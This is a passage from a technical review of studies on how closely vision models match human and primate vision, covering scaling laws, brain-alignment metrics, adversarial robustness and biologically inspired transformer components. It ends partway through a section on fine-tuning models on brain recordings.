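Accuracy shows how many errors an observer makes but not which images cause them. Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images right and wrong more often than chance would produce. Let c_obs be the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree in this sense on a share

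c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the errors overlap only as much as they would by chance, and 1 means they fall on exactly the same images.

Suppose that a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. Then c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many of their 20 errors they share:

| Errors in common | Both right or both wrong | κ |
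|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 images | 0 |
| 10 | 80 images | 0.38 |
| 20 | 100 images | 1 |

The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but only in the last could the person predict its failures from their own.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images. On most of these sets, the best models were at least as accurate as people, but people's errors were much more like other people's than like the models'. Training on 10 to 1,000 times more images often narrowed this gap, without any added biological priors.

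Shape bias rose with scale too. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023) reported that its largest model, ViT-22B, followed shape in 87% of decisions when shape and texture conflicted, compared with about 96% for people. EVNet, a much smaller network, reached only 48.9% even with its biological front end. But shape bias is weaker evidence of humanlike vision than error consistency, because a model can rely on shape and still make mistakes on different images than people do. The EVNet experiments also showed that a higher shape bias can come with lower accuracy.

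The training objective can matter as well as scale. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) turned text-to-image generators into classifiers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that these classifiers had a humanlike shape bias, near-human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, and errors that closely matched people's.

### Fitting a curve to alignment

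Comparing downloaded models can't show why one is more humanlike than another, because they differ in size, data and training method at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 models themselves, including ResNets, vision transformers and CORnet-S. The training images came from ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and some models were trained on only one image per category.

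To measure brain alignment, they chose one layer of the network for each of four macaque visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) and fitted a linear regression that predicts the area's recorded responses from that layer's features. They fitted it on 90% of the images and correlated its predictions with the real responses to the rest. To measure behavioural alignment, they used 240 images to test whether models and primates confuse the same kinds of object. This measure is related to error consistency, but it compares patterns of confusion instead of counting shared errors. They divided every score by the highest attainable value, so a perfect score is 1.

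They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a score to the resources spent on training:

L = E + A · X^(−α)

Here L is misalignment, or 1 minus the alignment score S, and X is the amount of computation, data or parameters. As X grows, the second term shrinks towards zero at a rate set by α. The constant E is the misalignment that would remain with unlimited resources, so 1 − E is the ceiling on alignment. With C as training computation in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves were

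S_behaviour = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

S_brain = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

They give these predictions:

| Training computation | Behavioural alignment | Brain alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ operations | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ operations | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ operations | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Brain alignment is already close to its ceiling of 0.48, while behavioural alignment is still rising towards a ceiling of 1. That rise is slow because the scaling exponent α is so small. Halving the remaining distance to perfect behavioural alignment would take on the order of 100,000 times more computation, and reaching 0.9 would take roughly 10³² operations. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

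The benefit of scale increased along the ventral stream, from V1 through V2, V4 and IT, and was largest for behaviour. A V1 front end could therefore make a model resemble V1 more closely, which larger training sets barely do. The VOneNet experiments showed that this wouldn't necessarily make the model more robust.

Adding training data improved alignment more than adding parameters. Under the fitted law, the best way to use ten times the computation is to train on about five times as many samples with twice as many parameters. ResNets trained with SimCLR instead of labels showed the same pattern, in which behavioural alignment kept rising while brain alignment levelled off.

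### Different architectures reach the same plateau

The first study relied on a few sets of macaque recordings, so its plateau could have been peculiar to them. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) repeated the analysis on eight datasets. Three were recorded with electrodes in macaques. The other five were recorded in people, two with fMRI and three with electroencephalography (EEG) or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detect the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head. Alignment levelled off in every type of recording, although the height of the plateau varied.

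Gokce and colleagues fitted the curves to their own models, then checked them against other groups' models, including the web-scale models CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. These followed the same trends and reached similar alignment despite large differences in size and training data, and web-scale pretraining did not raise their alignment above the plateau.

Architecture made a large difference only when training data was scarce. CORnet-S, whose layers imitate visual areas and feed their outputs back into themselves, aligned well with the brain after very little training, while vision transformers lagged. With more pretraining, the gap narrowed and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. In the first study, ResNets and EfficientNets had fairly brain-like features even before training. Gokce and colleagues suggest that pretraining can partly compensate for differences in architecture.

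This is direct evidence that data can replace a built-in biological prior. But the result is about brain alignment, and robustness may not follow the same pattern. The transformers also didn't learn everything a prior might supply, because all the architectures stopped well short of perfect alignment. That includes CORnet-S, so its particular form of recurrence doesn't seem to be what is missing.

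Part of the shortfall also comes from the measurement. Each score depends on a regression, which predicts poorly when fitted to few recordings, even if the model's features are good. In the 2026 study, fitting the regression to more pairs of images and brain responses raised alignment more than any other change. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves predicted perfect scores with enough pairs, so the ceiling of 0.48 is not a fixed property of vision models. Limited brain data is a weaker explanation for why alignment levelled off, since the amount of data stayed the same while pretraining grew. Gokce and colleagues also raised alignment slightly by fine-tuning models on brain recordings, so the plateau is not an absolute limit of the architectures.

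### Size, training and images in DINOv3

The EPFL group trained its own models on collections about the size of ImageNet or a little larger. Researchers at Meta, which developed DINOv3, could vary the training of a web-scale model directly, and they trained eight versions of it. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026) compares these versions with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four. Four of the versions, all trained on the same 1.7 billion images, differed only in size. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured fMRI responses.

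| Version | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The correlations are low partly because they are averages over much of the cortex. In its best-predicted spot, the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 reached 0.45.

Raugel and colleagues emphasize that larger models are more brain-like, but their results are also consistent with the benefit leveling off. Each version has about four times as many parameters as the one before, and the gain in average brain similarity shrinks from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002. In a separate analysis, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 0.09, though the two sets of averages may not be comparable. Most of the benefit of size appeared in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. In V1 and V2, increasing size helped only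 among the smallest models.

DINOv3 reached half of its final resemblance to fMRI recordings within the first 2% of training, after processing about 800 million images. It came to resemble early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex last. This order matched human development, since the areas it came to resemble last were those that grow most between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88). The model followed this order without a developmental schedule for its training images.

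To test the effect of image type, the group trained three identical networks on 10 million images each. One set contained ordinary web photographs, another satellite images and the third microscope images of cells. All three networks became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs did so most, even in V1. This suggests that a model needs training images similar to what people see. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. The people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs, so that network may have done better because the test images were more like its training images.

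The study bears on the dispute between nativism, which stresses innate structure, and empiricism, which stresses experience. Raugel and colleagues conclude that architecture gives a model the potential to resemble the brain, but that data remains critical. Their controlled experiments can't show how much innate structure matters, because all eight networks were transformers of the same design. They also compared seven other models of various kinds and found that the trained models resembled the brain to similar degrees, while the untrained ones varied more. The EPFL studies found a similar convergence.

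### Are better models becoming worse models of the brain?

A group at Brown University is more pessimistic about scale. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that as models approach and exceed human accuracy, they stop becoming more like primate vision and in some cases become less like it. Linsley and colleagues had already made this case for one brain area in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023).

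Their first evidence comes from Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. Alignment with macaque IT rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where models explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses, and fell at higher accuracies. They also tested hundreds of publicly available models on a second set of IT recordings and found a similar reversal. Of these models, 111 were as accurate as people on ImageNet and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019.

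Their second piece of evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game in which people highlighted the parts of a picture that mattered most for recognizing the object. The group compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most influenced a model's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, with its maps explaining about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate models matched people less well and tended to use backgrounds, textures or even watermarks.

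The evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a decline. Linsley and colleagues compared models from many sources and drew their trend lines through the best-aligned models at each level of accuracy, so a few unusual networks can influence where the line turns. When Gokce and Schrimpf trained models under controlled conditions, brain alignment flattened but did not clearly fall, and in the second EPFL study CLIP and DINOv3 followed the same flattening trend. When Linsley and colleagues looked for a cause of the decline, they found that size, training data and architecture did not explain the differences in alignment with IT among the more accurate models. The decline could still be real for models tuned to gain the last few points on ImageNet.

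The two groups disagree less about biological priors than their conclusions suggest. Gokce and colleagues found that pretraining makes architecture matter less. Linsley and colleagues accept that a network with few built-in constraints might learn the brain's strategies from the right data and objective, but they reject the assumption that ordinary web data and standard objectives are enough. They recommend large-scale training with more biologically realistic images and learning rules, and they showed that training a network to use the regions people had highlighted made it more humanlike.

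They do allow that some biological features may never emerge unless someone builds them in. One of their examples is neuronal noise, which gave VOneNet most of its robustness to attacks. If they are right, a model would not learn the most useful part of VOneNet's front end by training on more photographs.

### What an alignment score can miss

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) questions an assumption shared by both sides of this dispute, that a higher alignment score means a more brain-like model. The study compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second clips. V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video model, scored highest overall. For most visual areas, however, the average scores of several other models were within the statistical uncertainty of the best one. The top performers included models with little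 in common, such as a CLIP ResNet-50, a CLIP transformer and a model for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

In nearly every brain area, the best models predicted a person's brain activity through linear regression as well as another person's brain did. By that standard, the models have little room to improve, but few researchers would claim that they work like a visual cortex.

Höfling and colleagues therefore examined how each visual area relates to the others. The activity in one person's V1 resembles activity in another person's V1 closely, in neighbouring areas less closely, and in distant areas less still. The scores across all areas form a characteristic profile:

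α_V1 = [M(V1, V1), M(V1, V2), …, M(V1, area N)]

where M is any measure of similarity and the second area in each pair belongs to the other person. A good model of V1 should have the same profile when its features take the place of the first person's V1. The correlation between the two profiles gives a new score. A layer that predicts V1 and the late areas equally well would get a high ordinary score for V1 but a poor profile, because real V1 activity is not a good guide to the late areas.

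These profiles were very consistent from person to person, and no model reproduced them as well as another human brain did. Models with tied scores often had different profiles. The V-JEPA models did poorly, and requiring both a top score and a top profile ruled them out for most areas.

This weakens the claim that data has made architecture irrelevant. Models that reach the same score may resemble the brain in different ways, which an average over brain areas would hide. But this isn't evidence for biological priors, because Höfling and colleagues did not test models that have them. Someone would have to compare a network with and without a V1 front end to see whether the front end makes its profile more realistic. The new criterion also has no established link to robustness or to people's choices.

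### Does adversarial training make vision humanlike?

Adversarial training often makes models more humanlike, although it isn't based on the brain. Croce and colleagues found that it brought CLIP closer to people's judgments of similarity, and it also produced the best match to the ClickMe maps. The ClickMe result may partly reflect how Linsley and colleagues measured it. They computed each model's map from its gradients, and Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* that adversarial training makes gradients easier for people to interpret. Adversarial training could therefore make a model's map look more human without making its decisions more human.

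Bok and colleagues tested the link with brain activity instead. They trained a linear decoder to turn a person's fMRI response into the embedding of the image the person was viewing, then used the predicted embedding to pick that image out of a set. They kept the decoder and its training the same and changed only the target embeddings, which came from ordinary CLIP or from versions made robust with TeCoA or FARE. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI recordings, the robust embeddings always gave better results. The best version, trained with FARE at a budget of 4/255, raised the share of correct first choices by 13% relative to ordinary CLIP. Similarities between images in the robust embeddings also matched those in the fMRI data more closely, in a comparison that used no decoder.

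A second dataset gave similar results with objects the decoder had not seen during training. This is weaker support for TeCoA, because the test images came from ImageNet and TeCoA trains CLIP to separate ImageNet's classes. This objection applies less to the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose images come from elsewhere. A useful control would be CLIP fine-tuned for the same amount on clean images. Without it, the gain could come partly from the extra training rather than from robustness.

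In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf also adversarially fine-tuned ResNets for ten epochs. This improved their alignment, but only along the curve already fitted to ordinary models, with no sign that robustness training raised the maximum alignment.

An average score might miss a difference that attacks reveal. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, tested networks that predict fMRI responses in areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. The networks were almost equally accurate, so accuracy could not separate them. The researchers then searched for a small image change δ that would alter the predicted response r as much as possible:

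s = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, with δ inside a fixed budget

Image changes too faint for people to notice drastically changed the predictions of ordinary networks. The predicted response to a face in the face area could go from typical to extreme, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s predicted brain activity about as well as ordinary networks and were much more stable. Attacks on ordinary networks often failed to transfer to other architectures, which suggests that the weaknesses are specific to each network. Attacks on the robust networks changed images in more meaningful ways and had more general effects.

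McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that robust networks are better models of the brain. This assumes that real brain responses to the altered images would barely change, but they did not test this by scanning people who viewed the images. The assumption is plausible for a whole brain area when the person sees no difference. It is less safe for smaller groups of neurons, since the earlier experiments on macaque IT found small image changes that disturbed responses at individual recording sites.

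The clearest evidence against equating robustness with humanlike vision comes from Reznik and colleagues. They took four networks with high adversarial accuracy, two convolutional and two transformers, and generated images on which two of them disagreed. For networks f₁ and f₂ and classes A and B, an evolutionary search adjusted the input to an image generator to minimize

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

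The search looked for images that one network was confident showed class A and a second network was equally confident showed class B. It produced 1,008 images from eight classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to involve it, no better than guessing. A majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not too ambiguous for people to agree on. The networks still performed at chance on images where all ten people agreed.

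The overall average is 50% by design, because when two networks disagree, a person has to pick one of their answers and so agrees with exactly one network. One of the four networks could still have consistently matched people more often than the others, but none did.

Networks that were not used to create the images give a fairer measure of the general gap between networks and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more adversarially trained networks, which agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of choices on average. Two participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. The more robust networks did not agree with people more often, although a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed with only 17 networks.

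All 21 networks had received adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show whether that training helped. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment suggesting that it can. When ordinary and adversarially trained networks disagreed about small, simple images, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained ones. Their own result shows that this help has limits, perhaps because adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of each training photograph. People still largely agree on what they see in images further away.

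## Biological components inside vision transformers

A model of V1 does not fit naturally into a pretrained vision transformer, because the first layer takes ordinary pixels and the later layers were trained on the first layer's output. Researchers have instead put other ideas from biology inside transformers, such as inhibition between neurons and the sharp centre of the eye's field of view. These changes brought small gains on shifted and corrupted images and larger gains against adversarial attacks, but the attacks may have been too weak to be a good test.

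### Why a front end doesn't fit

A vision transformer begins with a patch embedding, which turns each patch into a list of numbers:

z = E · x + p

Here x contains the patch's pixel values, E is a learned matrix and p encodes the patch's position. For a colour patch of 16 × 16 pixels, x has 768 entries. The VOneBlock, VOneNet's fixed model of V1, produces 512 values at every fourth pixel in each direction. That makes 8,192 values for the same patch, which is too many for a matrix E sized for 768.

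A larger matrix would solve only the problem of size. The VOneBlock sets some negative responses to zero, discards the exact position of stripes and adds new noise on every run, so no matrix can turn its output back into the original pixels. The later layers would therefore receive inputs unlike those in pretraining. EVNet's model of the retina and thalamus outputs only four channels, which is closer to the three colours of an image, but those values would also differ from the ones the network was pretrained on. The patch embedding also isn't a stand-in for early vision that a better model could replace. Berrios and Deza (2022) note in *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* that it doesn't obviously correspond to anything in the retina, thalamus or V1.

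The transformer therefore has to relearn its features, copy them from an existing model, or adapt the ones it has.

| Method | Cost | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on ImageNet, with and without the front end | Moderate | The front end helps a transformer that has little data |
| Pretrain on web-scale data, with and without it | Very high | The front end adds something to scale |
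| Distil a web-scale model into a new transformer behind the front end | Between the two | The front end makes features learned at scale more robust |
| Attach the front end to a web-scale model and fine-tune | Lowest | The front end improves a model that has already finished training |

Pretraining a model twice, once with the biological component and once without, would give the clearest answer, but few groups could afford it. One pass through DINOv3's training set covers about 1.7 billion images, while a short fine-tuning run of five passes through ImageNet covers 6.4 million.

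Distillation needs no labels. If f is the pretrained model, B the front end and g the new transformer, a suitable loss is

L = mean ‖f(x) − g(B(x))‖²

With clean training images, this loss does not directly train the model to be robust. Distilling a second transformer without B would show how much robustness distillation produces by itself, and any further gain would come from the front end. The noise could hinder distillation, since Baidya and colleagues found that a noisy VOneNet learned little from a better teacher.

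Fine-tuning experiments need two baselines, each given the same amount of further training as the model with V1 filters. One keeps the original patch embedding, and the other adds noise after it, because noise gave VOneNet most of its protection against attacks. If the model with V1 filters is more robust than both baselines, that would be good evidence that the filters help. If it isn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the later layers might have needed more training to adjust to the filters.

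The front-end experiments by Dapello, Baidya, Barbulescu, Piper and their colleagues used none of these approaches, since all their back ends were convolutional. The main gap in their evidence is that it cannot show whether a model of early vision would make CLIP or DINOv3 more robust.

### Brain-like scores without a model of V1

Berrios and Deza adapted a pretrained transformer through further training, without adding a biological component. Their model, CrossViT-18, processes an image at two resolutions in separate streams that exchange information, and it had already been trained to classify ImageNet. They fine-tuned it for five epochs on images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees and altered with single-step adversarial attacks, at an L∞ budget of 2/255. Each adversarial training run took about 48 hours on a V100 GPU.

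The model came second in the 2022 Brain-Score competition. Berrios and Deza compared it with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had a VOneBlock in front.

| Model | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with VOneBlock | 0.531 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.492 |
| CrossViT before fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.442 |
| CrossViT after fine-tuning | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 | 0.488 |

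The transformer scored higher on V4, IT and behaviour, but lower on V1, V2 and, very slightly, the average. A network can therefore score well on later visual areas without a VOneBlock, though the comparison can't show what adding one would do for CrossViT, because the two models differ in architecture as well as training. Even a high V1 score doesn't require a built-in model of V1, since an ordinary pretrained ViT with 32-pixel patches reached 0.553 on that area.

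The fairer comparison is between versions of CrossViT with the same pretraining. The attacks in the table below took 20 steps. Corruption error is measured on ImageNet-C. Lower is better, and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scores 100.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack, 1/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Corruption error | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 6.6% | 0.1% | 51.0 | 45.7% |
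| Rotations | 79.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 73.1 | 37.4% |
| Attacks | 64.6% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 88.8 | 35.7% |
| Both | 73.5% | 64.8% | 31.7% | 79.5 | 41.1% |

The version with the highest Brain-Score resisted attacks far better than the original, but it was much worse on corruptions and somewhat worse on ImageNet-R. Its error on foggy images rose from 37.2 to 107.9, worse than AlexNet's. VOneNet had also lost accuracy in fog. Berrios and Deza had expected a more brain-like model to cope better with corruptions and called the result puzzling.

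The separate effects of rotations and attacks are hard to judge because training on attacks alone appears to have failed. The model trained that way kept 62.3% accuracy under a single-step attack at 1/255 but only 4.2% under a 20-step attack. Under ten-step attacks, its accuracy rose from 4.2% at a budget of 2/255 to 15.0% at 6/255, although a well-optimized attack should do at least as much damage with a larger budget. Both results suggest gradient masking, a known problem with training on single-step attacks. The rotations may have helped mainly by preventing this failure. The experiment also didn't include a CrossViT given five more epochs of ordinary training, so the comparison with the untreated model doesn't fully control for training time.

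Berrios and Deza repeated the procedure with four plain vision transformers. The average Brain-Score changed by −0.002 and +0.042 for the two small models and by +0.035 and +0.017 for the two larger ones, with no clear effect of size. These figures may contain a mistake, because two of the fine-tuned models, one small and one larger, have identical scores for V2, V4 and IT to three decimal places.

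### Inhibition between image patches

In ordinary self-attention, every patch receives a positive weight. The network can almost ignore a patch of background, but that patch can't count against anything. Some V1 neurons work differently: they respond to a preferred pattern, and the opposite pattern actively suppresses them. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, built a loose equivalent into a transformer. If s_ij is the raw score that measures how relevant patch j is to patch i, their method computes two sets of weights:

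a⁺_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

a⁻_ij = exp(−s_ij) / Σ_k exp(−s_ik)

The first is ordinary attention, and the second is largest for the least relevant patches. The network then subtracts one from the other,

ã_ij = max(a⁺_ij − α · a⁻_ij, 10⁻¹⁰)

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. It learns the strength of inhibition, α, during training, starting from 1. An invented example with three patches and α = 1 shows the effect:

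| Raw score | Ordinary attention | Inhibitory weight | Inhibited attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 2% | 76% |
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 24% |
| −2 | 1% | 94% | 0% |

Van der Wal and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on ImageNet, with and without inhibition, using the same settings and three runs of each. The baselines were a plain ViT and DeiT, a transformer whose training recipe makes better use of limited data. They trained DeiT with a stronger network as its teacher. They also used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The hardest test group is waterbirds on land.

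| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Waterbirds, hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.9% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| ViT-S with inhibition | 79.0% | 40.4% | 83.8% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 42.2% | 81.5% |
| DeiT-S with inhibition | 80.1% | 42.9% | 83.5% |

These are fair measurements of the added benefit, which is small. On Waterbirds, DeiT-S improved in the hardest group but got slightly worse in two others, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Inhibition had a much larger effect on attention. Among the most strongly attended regions, the share of attention on the object was over 25 percentage points higher than in the plain ViT. Evidently, background distraction did not cause most of the errors on ImageNet-R.

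Results from a rival design give some reason to think that the form of inhibition matters. The Differential Transformer, which engineers developed for language, also subtracts one attention map from another, but its vision version scored 39.2% on ImageNet-R, no better than the plain ViT. Not every kind of subtraction helps, then, but this doesn't show that the resemblance to V1 helped.

Van der Wal and colleagues report that inhibition gave the best relative score on common corruptions. This score measures how much accuracy a model loses compared with its own accuracy on clean images. They did not test adversarial attacks, and they trained only small classifiers, so the effect of size is unknown. The gain on ImageNet-R was slightly smaller with DeiT-S, the better-trained baseline (0.7 points rather than 1.0), but that difference is within the variation between runs.

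### Choosing where to look

The human eye sees fine detail only in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, and it moves to bring different parts of a scene into that area. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, added two modules to a transformer with this in mind. One uses small convolutions to describe each patch at three scales, so that it includes some of its surroundings. The other decides, in every block of layers, which patches to process and which to pass on unchanged. An added loss keeps the number of selected patches near a target:

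L = L_task + λ · mean (q_b − β)²

where q_b is the share of patches selected in block b, β is the target share, and the mean runs over all blocks. The usual target was 50%, which cut the number of arithmetic operations by about a third.

Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that their network is inspired by the eye but does not model it. The network processes every part of the image at the same level of detail and selects many places at once instead of moving from one to the next.

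They compared the design with DeiT at three sizes, using the same training settings. They trained the models on ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes. Each table cell shows accuracy without the new modules, then with them.

| Size | Clean | Under attack | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 64.4 → 67.1% | 17.6 → 24.7% | 40.8 → 43.5% |
| Small | 80.9 → 81.9% | 26.3 → 33.3% | 56.0 → 57.8% |
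| Base | 81.5 → 82.2% | 30.0 → 40.8% | 56.9 → 57.2% |

As the model grew, the gain on corruptions shrank from 2.7 points to 1.8 and then to 0.3, which is within the variation between runs. The gain under attack stayed at about 7 points and then rose to 10.8. The EVNet experiments with PRIME showed the same split, but this result is weak evidence about scale because the experiment added parameters without adding data. Even without the new modules, the base model was hardly better than the small one, probably because 130,000 images are too few for it.

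The gain on corruptions seems to come from the convolutions, and selecting patches reduces it. When the small model processed every patch, it scored 62.9% on corruptions, 6.9 points above DeiT. With a target of processing 50% of patches, the gain fell to 1.8 points, and with a target of 20%, the model scored 7.8 points below DeiT. Convolutions build in locality, which a transformer has trouble learning from so few images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that convolutional layers before a transformer stopped helping larger models, so this gain may well disappear with more data.

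Accuracy under attack, by contrast, rose from 32.5% with every patch processed to 45.9% with a target of 20%. Ignoring most of the image could remove much of the attack, but it could also make the network's weaknesses harder for the attacker to find. Each patch is either processed or skipped, so a tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't affect that choice, and the gradient carries no information about how to alter it. All 12 attacks relied on gradients, and Akkaya and colleagues ran them against this all-or-nothing version.

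Eleven of the 12 attacks also took ten steps or fewer, whereas attacks on EVNet kept getting stronger up to about 32 steps. Some were weak even against the ordinary DeiT. Its tiny version kept 16.8% accuracy under APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, but only 1.1% under a simpler attack with the same budget and number of steps. A better test would attack the smooth approximation of the selection step that Akkaya and colleagues used in training, and would add attacks that need no gradients. Until someone runs such a test, the gain under attack and its apparent growth with size remain unconfirmed.

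### Recurrence in place of self-attention

Inhibition and patch selection modify self-attention but keep it. Thomas Serre, a member of the Brown University group that doubts scale alone will produce humanlike vision, wants to replace it with recurrence. In the visual cortex, signals travel backwards and sideways as well as forwards, so a neuron's response keeps changing as other neurons react. Artificial recurrent networks have been slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before. State space models reduce this problem. In their basic form, they update an internal state h with each new input x by a linear rule,

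h_t = A · h_(t−1) + B · x_t

and because the rule is linear, a computer can work out many steps in parallel.

Serre presented an architecture of this kind in *Scaling Laws vs. Neural Laws*, a plenary talk at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. According to the abstract, the architecture passes simple cognitive science tests that transformers fail, and on ImageNet it "traces more favorable scaling laws than transformers". If true, this would be the most direct evidence that a biological prior can remain useful as models grow. But the abstract gives no figures, model sizes or training details, so the result is preliminary.

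Transformers may also develop something like recurrence without being built for it. *Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (Jacobs, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) finds that the layers of large vision transformers group into blocks, and proposes a "Block-Recurrent Hypothesis" to explain this. If so, built-in recurrence would supply part of what training already produces, perhaps more efficiently. Efficiency is the main claim of *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics* (Adeel and Bilal, 2026), which bases a change to attention on pyramidal neurons in the cortex. It reports that the modified model learned ImageNet faster than a standard ViT, with fewer layers and with computation that grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches.

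A "more favourable" scaling law could mean several things, and the value of a prior depends heavily on which one is meant. As an invented example, suppose that a transformer's error follows the usual form, E + A · X^(−α), with E = 0.1, A = 0.5 and α = 0.2, where X is the amount of training relative to some starting point. The table shows how many percentage points a rival architecture would gain if it improved just one of these constants.

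| Improvement | X = 1 | X = 1,000 | X = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| α rises from 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| E falls from 0.10 to 0.08 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A lower A gives an early gain that shrinks with more training. A higher α gives a gain that grows at first, then shrinks as both models approach the same floor. Only a lower E gives a gain that lasts however long the models are trained. Serre's claim is also about ImageNet, and the abstract doesn't mention corruptions or attacks. Evidence about robustness would require curves of accuracy on altered images, for a recurrent model and a transformer trained on the same data.

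## Tuning large pretrained models on brain recordings and human judgements

Neural fine-tuning avoids the main practical obstacle to a V1 front end because it keeps a pretrained network's architecture and adjusts only its weights. It also takes far less compute than pretraining a model twice. Researchers have applied it to vision transformers, CLIP and multimodal models with up to 104 billion parameters, and the tuned models usually predict brain activity better. But none of this work on large models shows that they also became more robust. There is better evidence that training on people's judgements of which pictures belong together improves robustness, though only to natural distribution shift. It is also debatable whether such judgements are a biological prior.

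### Changing the features behind a fixed readout

Gokce and colleagues, whose scaling curves showed brain alignment levelling off with more pretraining, also tried to raise it with brain recordings. They began with networks that had learned to classify ImageNet and worked in four steps:

1. For each brain area, choose the layer whose features best predict the recorded responses.
2. Fit a linear readout from that layer to the recordings, separately for each person or monkey.
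3. Freeze the readouts.
4. Update the network itself, alternating batches of pictures that have brain responses with batches of labelled ImageNet photographs.

The loss combines the two kinds of batch:

L = λ_img · L_img + λ_neural · L_neural

L_img is the usual classification error, which keeps the network from forgetting its task. The neural term is the average over the pictures in a batch of

Σ ‖y_rs − ŷ_rs‖² / p_rs

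where the sum runs over areas r and subjects s, y_rs is the recorded response, ŷ_rs is the readout's prediction, and p_rs is the number of recorded values. Dividing by p_rs stops large areas from dominating the loss.

Li and colleagues objected to predicting neural responses directly because the readout could compensate for distorted features. Freezing the readout prevents this, so the network can lower the neural loss only by changing its features.

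### A small gain in brain alignment

For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, mean alignment over eight datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, where 1 is a perfect score. ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The tuning thus closed about 1% of the gap to a perfect alignment score and increased the number of classification errors by about 6%.

The gain is small but doesn't seem to be limited to one dataset. On average, alignment rose by 0.011 on new images from the dataset used for tuning, by 0.006 on other datasets with the same type of recording, and by 0.005 on datasets with other types of recording. For example, a network tuned on fMRI also became slightly better at predicting electrode recordings from macaques. Tuning on recordings shuffled across images lowered alignment, even on datasets not used for tuning, so the gain depended on matching images with the correct responses. For most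 datasets, alignment kept rising with more recordings.

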